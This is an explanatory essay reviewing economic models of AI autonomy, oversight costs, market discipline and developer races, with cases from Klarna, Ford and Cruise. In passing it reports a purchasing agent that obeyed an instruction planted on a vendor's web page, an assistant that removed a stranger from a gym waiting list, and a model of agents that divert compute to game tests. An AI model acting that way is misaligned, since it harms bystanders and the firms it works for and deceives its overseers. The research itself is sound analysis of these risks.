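If h is one half and the workers' knowledge is 0.5, a solver can support four of them. They get stuck on two problems on average, and those two requests fill the solver's time. If the solver is an expert with knowledge of 0.95, each worker succeeds 95% of the time and the team produces 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. If all five worked alone, they would produce 4 × 0.5 + 0.95 = 2.95. The team produces more because the expert spends no time on problems the workers can solve themselves.

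Now add an AI system with knowledge of 0.75 and enough computing power to run 20 copies, each as fast as a person. In the model, a worker can take a problem to only one helper. If the AI may only advise, the workers can ask it instead of the expert, and each succeeds 75% of the time. The expert earns more working alone than by paying the workers enough to keep them, so the five people produce 4 × 0.75 + 0.95 = 3.95. One copy can advise all four workers and the other 19 are unused, so competition drives the price of advice to zero.

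If the AI may also do the work, no copy has to sit idle. One copy advises the four workers as before. The expert now helps copies of the AI. These get stuck half as often as the human workers did, so the expert can support eight, which produce 8 × 0.95 = 7.6. The remaining 11 copies work alone and produce 8.25.

Advice is no longer free, because a copy that gives advice could have produced 0.75 by working alone. Each worker uses a quarter of a copy's time, pays about 0.19 for it and keeps 0.56. The expert pays 6 for eight copies and keeps 1.6. Incomes in the three cases are:

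| | No AI | AI only advises | AI also does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker | 0.50–0.71 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Expert | 0.95–1.80 | 0.95 | 1.60 |
| Owners of the computers | – | 0 | 15.00 |
| Total output | 3.80 | 3.95 | 18.85 |

Without AI, the split between the workers and the expert depends on which of them is harder to find.

### Output against inequality

Ide and Talamàs prove that the same pattern holds in an economy with people at every level of knowledge. Total output is higher when AI is autonomous. But the least knowledgeable people earn more when AI can only advise, because it then helps them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable earn more when AI is autonomous, because it can do routine work under their supervision. A government that limited AI to advice would therefore give up some output for less inequality.

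Autonomous AI that is fairly weak can also leave the least knowledgeable people worse off than they would be with no AI. The best experts switch from helping people to supervising AI, so the remaining workers have to rely on less able helpers. Once the AI is good enough, the least knowledgeable gain too, but less than they would from AI that only advised.

Some evidence fits the model. Several studies of AI assistants, including one in customer support, found that they helped the least skilled people most. For autonomous AI, Ide and Talamàs cite research showing that adverts for entry-level office jobs fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while adverts for executives rose. The research on adverts is weak support, because ChatGPT was then a chatbot that took no actions, and firms change their hiring for many other reasons.

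The model is a poor guide to how much a limit on autonomy would reduce output. In the example, most of the gain comes from the 20 copies, and with 100 copies the owners would earn 75 instead of 15. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant, meaning that there are more copies of the AI than people can work with. The extra copies produce nothing unless they can work alone, so it follows almost directly that autonomy raises output. Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is always more work to do. If computing power outgrew the supply of work, everyone who knew less than the AI would become unemployed.

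The model also understates the harm from mistakes. When a copy fails at a problem, it produces nothing and does no other damage, so the loss is never more than the value of the task. It also has no middle option in which AI does the work and a person approves the important steps.

### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, puts numbers on a similar comparison. It simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people and multiply. Output, Y, depends on physical capital, K, the level of technology, A, and the amount of labour:

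Tool World: Y = K^0.35 · (A·H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 · (A·(H + ω·M))^0.65

H is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many human workers one agent can replace. The supply of labour grows only as fast as the population in Tool World, but in Agent World firms can add to it by buying computers. Agents also do research, which raises A for everyone. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can replicate themselves, so their number grows faster than the stock of computers.

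Since nobody knows the right values for an economy like this, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. One agent could do the work of 1 to 10 people in production and 1 to 20 in research. On average, Tool World grew by 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, but by 2045 Agent World's GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's.

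The average ratio of 3.6 is higher than the ratio in a typical run. An economy that grows 3.8 points faster for 20 years ends up about 1.038^20 = 2.1 times as large. At the median gap of 2.6 points, it ends up about 1.7 times as large. The average is higher because growth compounds, so a few extreme runs raise it a lot. For example, if Agent World ended up 1.7 times as large in nine runs and 20 times as large in the tenth, the average would be 3.5. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger.

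### How much of the gap comes from autonomy?

Much of the gap comes from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. In Tool World, population growth slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year, and AI can raise a researcher's output by at most 90%, however advanced it becomes. In Agent World, every agent is at least as productive as a person, and people and agents are perfect substitutes. Agent World therefore leaves out bottlenecks like those in software, where the gains from AI were smaller for releasing software than for writing code.

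The two worlds differ in capability as well as autonomy. Tool World has a range of narrow systems, while Agent World has AI that matches or exceeds people in every field. The 3.8 points therefore measure the combined effect of having much more capable AI and letting it act alone. To isolate the effect of autonomy, we would need a third world where AI is as capable as in Agent World but people approve its important actions. Growth there would probably fall between that of the other two.

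It is hard to say how much limits on autonomy would slow growth. In the simulations, growth rose only slightly while agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. Once they made up at least 90%, Agent World's growth rate was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045. A rule that kept half of all research jobs for people would therefore prevent nearly all of the explosive growth. A rule that a person must approve a few major decisions might prevent much less of it, because a few people could oversee many agents.

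The gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma calls this number "highly speculative" and uses a range in which the highest value is a thousand times the lowest. The share of GDP invested in computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%, also matters a great deal.

Agent World also assumes that agents are safe. They cause no accidents, pursue what people want and replace workers without social disruption. Sytsma assumes this deliberately, to find an upper limit on the economic benefits. The result is best read as an estimate of what limits on autonomy might cost if agents would have been safe without them.

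### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer than they already are. Jones uses a standard utility function, which gives a score for well-being, *u*, at each level of consumption, *c*:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

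u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

Death scores zero, and the constant ū is included so that life scores above zero. γ sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

In Jones's worked example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times their annual consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so a 10% gain outweighs it. But as people get richer, they have more to lose, and another 10% of consumption improves their lives less. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the 1% risk is then as bad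 as losing 10% of consumption, which cancels the gain.

How soon that happens depends on γ. With today's consumption set to 1:

- If γ is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means that consumption has risen about 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
- If γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years. The total risk is 4%.
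- If γ is 3, consumption should rise by only 27%, which takes 2.4 years. The total risk is 2%.

The acceptable risk thus falls from one in three to about one in 50, although the AI is equally useful and dangerous in each case. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should not use the AI at all for any of these values of γ.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either dies out at once or enjoys the benefits of AI from then on. This version shows why even unlimited wealth may not justify much risk. If γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and could never exceed 7. For a rise from 6 to 7, it would be worth accepting at most a one in seven chance of extinction. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring about half of that benefit anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%. The highest acceptable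 risks are:

| γ | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI also cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. This makes much larger risks acceptable, because extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in that way. The case for taking risks with AI is much stronger if it would cure diseases than if it would only make people richer. But cures are a reason to accept the extra risk of autonomy only if autonomous AI would find them much faster than researchers could with AI that only advised.

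Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Without medical gains, it falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more, but with them it can rise above 90%, because many future generations would live longer. Jones doesn't count extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths, but notes that many people would. Doing so would lower the acceptable risk.

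Jones chose the annual risks of 1% and 2% for illustration, and the model covers the use of AI in general. Applying it to limits on autonomy requires comparing the extra growth and extra risk that autonomy brings. If Sytsma's average gap of 3.8 points were all due to autonomy, and a year of life were worth six years of consumption, autonomy would be worth having only if it added less than 3.8 / 6 = 0.63 percentage points to the annual risk of extinction. At the median gap, the limit would be 0.43 points.

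### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its slower growth. This is a single sum for the whole period to 2045, equivalent to raising Tool World's output by 10% to 23%. The lower figures are for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the few runs with exceptionally fast growth.

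For the United States, even the lower figure puts the cost of limiting autonomy at about $32 trillion. Agent World does not estimate the value of avoiding a catastrophe, which would have to be weighed against that cost, because it assumes that agents are safe. Sytsma describes the threshold as relatively modest, given what a catastrophe could destroy.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, offers a way to estimate how much risk would justify the cost. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or more than a year's GDP per person. If GDP is about $90,000 per person, Sytsma's range is $108,000 to $252,000 per person. By Jones's method, avoiding a 1.1% to 2.5% risk of death is worth that much.

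Limits on autonomy would therefore be worth their cost if they lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by 2045 by between 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% should favour limits that would remove a quarter of it, but someone who thinks it is 0.5% should reject even limits that would remove all of it, unless they also prevented enough lesser harm. Both could accept Sytsma's figure, because it includes no estimate of how large the risk is or how much of it the limits would remove. Limits in one country might remove little of the risk if developers elsewhere carried on without them.

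Governments have paid a lot to reduce smaller risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, an earlier version of the same work, estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19.

The threshold would be higher if the difference in growth continued after 2045. Sytsma estimates that safety would then have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual GDP. By the same measure, limits would have to lower the risk by about 2 to 7 percentage points.

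A temporary delay would cost much less. Sytsma's median estimate is that having agents that can replicate themselves one year sooner is worth about 60% of GDP, or $54,000 per American. So a one-year delay to work on safety would be worthwhile if the work lowered the risk of extinction by a little over half a percentage point.

### Starting slowly and learning

Society can allow AI some autonomy without allowing full autonomy. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The model isn't specifically about autonomy, but assistive AI could be the old technology and autonomous agents the new one.

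In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts, because it also covers lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so by Bayes' rule the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40. If a disaster does happen, its annual damage in each affected sector is one to five times what the sector produces, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.

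The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then add others as confidence grows. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. By the paper's formula, about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years and about 29% after 30, so most should switch in the last decade.

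If the new technology adds 1.8 points to growth instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly in two ways. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement also makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes future output matter more compared with today's, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This holds only when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

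These timetables are illustrations, and the model has to assume that growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example. Growth in Sytsma's Agent World averages 5.8%, which is above that limit. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. But people have learned much of what they know about how AI agents fail by running them, so they might learn little by waiting to use them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it could justify experiments in a few sectors.

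Years of safe use may also be weak evidence that the next AI model will be safe, because the technology keeps changing. Models behaved very differently from one another in the simulations that followed the UK AI Security Institute's July incident.

The advice to start where mistakes do little damage and can be reversed depends much less on the exact numbers, and it matches what the cyber security agencies recommend for agents. But firms left to themselves would move faster, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the social damage, so a firm whose sector could cause damage of four times its output takes into account only twice its output. Where their formula says full adoption should take about 43 years, these firms would complete it in about 31. They might also adopt in the wrong order, since the sectors that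 could do most harm to society are not always those where the firms themselves have most to lose.

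## Do markets punish firms that give AI too much autonomy?

A market punishes a firm for giving AI too much autonomy only if the firm itself loses money when its AI systems do harm. By the break-even rule, a check is worth its cost, w·t, if it prevents a larger expected loss, p·c·L, but a firm that bears only a share *s* of each loss, while other people bear the rest, will keep the check only when:

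s·p·c·L > w·t

In the earlier example, where the AI system errs 2% of the time and an error costs $5,000, a $10 check prevents $70 of expected loss. If the firm bears 10% of the loss, the check saves it only $7, so it gains $3 per action by dropping the check. Other people lose $63, for a net loss of $60. The firm would keep the check only if it bore more than a seventh of the loss.

As AI systems improve, such a firm also stops checking too early. With these numbers, the check benefits society by more than it costs until the error rate falls below about 0.29%, but the firm drops it at about 2.9%. In general, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss stops checking at an error rate ten times as high as the one at which it should stop.

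### Why firms bear only part of the loss

For a firm to pay for harm its AI agent causes, victims have to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and get compensation. Suppose they notice half of the agent's harmful errors, trace 40% of those to the firm, and then recover half of what they lost. The firm pays for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, of the harm.

Losses caused by agents are especially hard to trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists five joint causes of the purchasing agent's forty bad orders: the vendor's web page that contained the instruction, the search that retrieved the page, the model that followed it, the authority to place orders, and the review schedule that let the agent repeat the mistake. Several companies may be responsible for these, and each can blame the others. A court can't divide the loss among them without a record that links the agent's decisions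 to its actions.

A firm also can't pay out more than it has. If an agent causes $5 million of damage and its deployer has $500,000, the deployer bears at most a tenth of the loss, however good the evidence against it is.

The share can also exceed one. If a $5,000 error drives away customers who would have brought in $20,000 of profit, the firm loses more than its victims do, so it has reason to check more than the direct damage would justify.

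### When competition helps and when it hurts

A monopolist that bears 10% of the loss would also gain $3 by dropping the check, so competition isn't the original cause of the problem. But competition affects whether a firm can afford to keep the check. If its managers want to avoid harming people, a firm that earns $20 per action can give up the $3, while one that earns $2 would make a loss. Thin margins also leave firms with smaller reserves to pay for damage, so they bear a smaller share of a large loss.

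Competition can also favour safety, if customers bear the losses and can see which firms check. Suppose the customer bears $2,500 of the $5,000 loss. The check is then worth $35 per action to her, and it costs the firm only $3 more than it saves. A firm that checks could charge $10 more per action and still be the better deal, so its rivals would have to start checking too.

If customers can't tell whether a firm checks its AI's work, any firm can claim that it does, and nobody will pay extra for the claim. A firm that does check has higher costs but no more customers. Catalini and colleagues expect this to turn the market for AI agents into what economists call a market for lemons, after the slang for bad used cars, in which cheaper, unchecked work drives out checked work.

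Markets may not punish firms for harm to bystanders, because customers may not care about it even when they can see it. One AI assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its own user into a class. Competition to please that user would not have protected the stranger.

Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case of hidden quality, from a model by the economists Ely and Szentes. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some tend to copy themselves faster than others. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish the fast copiers from machines that work properly, the fast copiers take over in every stable equilibrium. The machines end up producing only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on machines that reproduce themselves, which is far from how firms buy AI today, but it shows how badly prices can fail when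 buyers can't judge quality.

### Automation gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that the problem will grow, because the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the result. They rank tasks by difficulty, *i*, from 0 to 1, and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w·T / S

*K* is computing power, *w* is an expert's wage, *T* is the time until the result shows whether the work was good, and *S* is the expert's experience. *T* is a few seconds for a programmer whose code doesn't run, but it may be years for an investor in a start-up. Experience helps because an expert can often predict the result without waiting for it.

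A firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a person, and verifies the result when that costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. This sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Verification is affordable | Verification costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

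Doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks that are cheap to automate, until all of them are. It doesn't make verification cheaper, because verification depends on experienced people, who become scarcer as AI takes over the routine work they learn from. In the model, if AI takes over half of that work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. Tasks therefore move into the runaway risk zone, where firms can profitably use agents but can't afford to check them.

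The harm in the model is proportional to the number of agents, the share of their work that nobody verifies, and the degree of misalignment. Suppose 1,000 agents leave 40% of their work unverified, and a tenth of that unverified work serves an aim other than the user's. This wastes the equivalent of 40 agents' work. If the number of agents grows tenfold and the unverified share rises to 70%, the waste grows to the equivalent of 700 agents' work, even if the degree of misalignment stays the same.

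The less of the loss from AI failures a firm bears, the less it will spend on verification, and if it bears none, it will spend as little as it can. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to keep paying experts to check AI in fields such as medicine and finance, where failure is expensive for the firm, but not where the harm is spread thinly over many people or takes years to appear. They argue that firms also check too little because verification produces knowledge about how agents fail, and tools for catching the failures, which other firms can use for free. Even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would ignore this benefit to others.

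The paper sketches this market failure without deriving it in full, and doesn't measure how much work falls into each zone. It also relies heavily on the assumption that verification needs human time. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than people did, which suggests that computing power can reduce the human time needed for at least some kinds of checking, even if AI reviewers share blind spots with the agents they review. Catalini and colleagues also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify however hard they were to produce. The prediction is most convincing for work whose faults take years to show, because even a faster reviewer would have to wait for the evidence.

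### Can prices restrain a misaligned agent?

So far, the firm has decided how much to check. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers what happens when the firm can't control how its agent uses the resources it receives. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

In the model, each firm gives its agent an amount of computing power, *A*. The agent spends part of this on useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task. A coding agent might, for example, work on passing its performance tests without producing the software its owner wants. It chooses *b* to maximise:

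m·Π(A − b) + ψ·log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on useful computing power, A − b. The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which is worth nothing to the owner. ψ is the weight the agent gives this score, so a higher ψ means greater misalignment. b₀ determines how quickly the benefit of further diversion shrinks.

The remaining symbol, *m*, is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep. Diversion raises the risk of a disaster that affects every firm, such as an attack that spreads through shared computer systems. If *X* is the total amount of diversion, the probability of disaster is:

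q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ sets how dangerous diversion is. After a disaster, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq.

Wage changes limit how much computing power AI agents divert from useful work. If agents everywhere divert more, software firms have less useful computing power, so they want fewer engineers, and wages fall. Cheaper engineers make the remaining useful computing power more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return some of their capacity to useful work.

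This is not punishment in the usual sense, because no customer leaves and nobody replaces the agent. It works only because the agent gives some weight to its firm's profit. An agent whose only objective was its test score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. But if ψ is small enough, useful work is always worth more to a misaligned agent than diversion, so it diverts nothing.

### How shared risk weakens the restraint

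In Pinter's model, a disaster reduces the firm's profit but not the agent's score. When disaster becomes more likely, profit counts for less in the agent's choice, so diversion becomes more attractive. Each agent therefore has more reason to divert if the others do.

This can produce two stable equilibria with the same firms, agents and technology. In one numerical example, a disaster destroys 99% of income:

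| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Probability of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit firms expect to keep | 86% | 2% |

Low diversion sustains itself because firms can expect to keep most of their profit, which makes useful work worthwhile, while high diversion persists because little profit is left to protect. A third equilibrium, with 35% diverted, is unstable because a small change in agents' expectations would move the economy away from it. If ψ were about 18% higher, the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear, leaving only the high-diversion one. Small increases in misalignment could therefore do little harm for a long time before a further small increase suddenly does a great deal.

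Two equilibria are possible with these numbers, but they may not be likely. Having two requires a disaster that is both very destructive and very sensitive to diversion. If a disaster reduced the agent's score as much as the firm's profit, this feedback would disappear, although diversion would still put other people at risk.

### Too much AI, or too little?

Firms in Pinter's model also decide how much computing power to buy, and with a single sector they buy too much. Each owner takes into account diversion by its own agent but treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed. When all owners buy more computing power, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The extra diversion makes disaster more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In the paper's example, firms install about 16% more computing power than would be best for people.

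With two sectors, firms in one of them may buy too little computing power. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices that run it. If device makers buy more computing power, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The higher price gives software agents a reason to do more useful work. In the example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%, so the improvement in software outweighs the small increase in diversion among device agents. Device makers don't benefit from the improvement, so they buy less computing power than would be best. If buyers can easily substitute one product for the other, expansion by device makers no longer reduces total diversion.

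A tax on all AI capacity would therefore reduce some investment that makes the economy safer. In the example, a small charge on software firms' computing power makes people better off, but the same charge on device makers makes people worse off. A charge on both does more good than harm.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. More verification isn't always better. When every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work and firms bid up engineers' wages, which cancels part of the benefit. But if firms move a little of their spending from computing power to verification, people are better off. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output hardly changes, while diversion and the risk of disaster fall. For a deployer, this would mean running slightly fewer agents and checking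 them better.

Putting many firms' agents under a single controller could reduce diversion or increase it. A large controller has a reason for restraint because diversion endangers all its clients. But it also benefits from the lower wages that diversion causes, a benefit each small agent would ignore.

To see which case is realistic, Pinter asked AI models to estimate the missing numbers. Four models each gave three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. Their central estimates gave only one equilibrium, in which agents diverted between 1% and 7% of computing power. The chance of a disaster that destroyed at least 5% of output was between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk added almost nothing to diversion. In two of the 36 alternative scenarios the models supplied, the chance of disaster was much higher, at 68% and 83%.

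These figures are guesses by AI models about how AI agents behave, so they are not evidence that the risk is low. The low level of diversion also follows largely from one input, the models' estimate of how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. Pinter suggests measuring how much computing power agents actually divert and how they respond to prices, which would be a much better test.

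### When every firm replaces its workers

Autonomy can hurt other firms even if AI systems never make a mistake. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) point out in *The AI Layoff Trap* that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but the worker then spends less, which reduces demand for every firm in the sector. If *N* firms share the market equally, each bears 1/*N* of the lost demand from its own layoffs. This fraction plays the same role as *s* in the break-even rule, and it shrinks as the number of competitors grows.

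Suppose that a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do the same job for $30, a saving of $70. New jobs or benefits replace 30% of the lost wage, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products. Each layoff then costs the sector $35 in sales. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, with the cost of introducing AI rising from nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hardest. These are the paper's illustrative parameters, put into dollars, and they give the following results:

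| Number of firms | Lost sales that each firm counts, per layoff | Share of jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 7 | $5 | 65% | $1.63 |
| Very many | Almost $0 | 70% | Almost $0 |

A monopolist stops at automating 35% of jobs because it counts all the lost sales. In a market with very many firms, each automates twice as many jobs, and together they lose the entire gain in profit. They can't avoid this even if they all foresee it, because each firm earns more by automating no matter what its rivals do. Better AI can make the problem worse. If it also raises output, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all of them automate.

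The effect reverses if displaced workers find better-paid jobs. Automation then increases spending, each firm receives only part of the benefit, and competitive firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, because workers laid off in earlier waves often suffered large, lasting pay cuts.

The model supports only part of the claim about competition and autonomy, because it concerns labour that AI replaces, not accidents or misaligned agents. A perfectly safe AI system would cause the same loss. The model also probably exaggerates that loss. It assumes that workers spend half their income on their own sector's products, which is plausible for a whole economy but not for a single sector such as software. In the baseline model, the sector produces as much as before, so lower spending means lower prices. The calculation includes the fall in profits and wages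 but not the benefit to buyers who pay less.

### Firms that brought people back

If markets correct excessive autonomy where the firm bears the loss, we would expect firms to give AI less autonomy when it disappoints their customers or raises their costs. Several firms have done this.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, gave its AI assistant much of its customer service in early 2024. According to 字母榜's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese article about companies that regret replacing staff with AI, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's customer chats. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time employees and expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit that year. But in 2025 the company started recruiting people for customer service again, according to Bussewitz's *What to consider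 if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (2026). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that it had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs.

Customer service is a favourable case for market discipline, because the person who gets a bad answer is the customer, who usually notices at once and can go elsewhere. Failures are also frequent enough to measure. If only 1% of 2.3 million conversations went badly, Klarna would hear from up to 23,000 unhappy customers a month. Klarna still took more than a year to change course, and then did so only partly. It added people so that customers could reach a human, but kept the assistant.

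Ford pays for warranty repairs and recalls, so it bears a large share of the loss when a faulty part gets through. In June 2026, it said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected, according to Bussewitz. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, as saying the company had mistakenly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. Ford still credits AI with some of its later improvement in quality, so it seems to have changed how people and AI share the work, as Klarna did.

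It is hard to know how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. A Careerminds survey described by 字母榜 found more regret and rehiring. Of the 600 human resources staff surveyed, all of whom had been involved in layoffs during the previous year, 54.6% said the cuts had not been worthwhile because AI needed more human oversight than expected, and only 8.4% said an AI-driven reorganisation had fully met expectations. Among companies that had made such cuts, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the jobs, and over half had started rehiring within six months. Careerminds sells services to companies that lay people off, and human resources staff may be more sceptical of layoffs than their finance departments, so the survey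 could overstate regret and rehiring.

The reversals are good evidence that firms respond to their own losses. They provide little evidence about harm to others, because a firm that profits from an AI system that harms other people has no such reason to bring staff back. Most of the reversals also involved AI that did a job badly every day. A firm gets much less warning of a rare but serious error. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a month and makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000, the firm will on average run it for more than eight years before the first disaster. Until then, the firm will look more efficient than a competitor that pays for checks.

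### Cruise and the accident of October 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, did suffer for harming a bystander. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, because its software had not detected that she was underneath.

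Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change their software, and lost its chief executive. In December it cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

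This punishment was far larger than the direct cost of the accident. Federal fines for Cruise's incomplete and false reports came to only about $2 million. In the break-even rule, *s* was well above one. It is less clear how much of the punishment was for autonomy. Cruise might have recovered its permits sooner if it had been open about the dragging, and General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the service when it withdrew.

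The market also did not impose most of the penalty on Cruise. Its passengers were not the people at risk, and it stopped carrying them because a regulator acted, not because they had all chosen a rival. The regulator could act quickly because the harm was severe and visible, the car belonged to one identifiable company, and that company needed a permit to operate. Most firms that use AI agents to write code, send emails or place orders have no comparable permit to lose, and the people they harm may never find out which agent was responsible.

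## Do rival developers take more risk than they would alone?

A developer that rushes out a dangerous AI system may harm the public and ruin its rivals. Researchers who model races between developers often assume that a disaster would end every developer's profits. Each developer then has some reason to be careful, but it considers only its own loss. It may take more risk than it would without rivals, or more than all the rivals would choose if they decided together. A model can give different answers for these two comparisons.

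The models cover how fast developers work and how much effort they put into safety. They apply to autonomy only if a developer has to give AI systems more autonomy to gain speed or profit, for example by letting agents run its experiments without approval.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

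Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Skill is random and lies between 0 and µ, so a larger µ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth e·s more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n when there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

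e·s/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

If e and µ are both 1 and there are two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance is 80%. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing from speed. Each extra team makes the race more dangerous because it lowers the chance that any one team's precautions will matter.

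If all the teams know one another's skill, the most skilled team still wins, but it has to cut its precautions enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. When e is 1, its safety level can't exceed its lead in skill. With two teams, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. With five teams, it averages one sixth, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 83%.

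Knowing the teams' skill levels can do more harm when skill matters more. If µ, the importance of skill, is 4, two teams that know neither team's skill level take no risk, but two that know both have a 23% chance of disaster because they sometimes find that they are close in skill.

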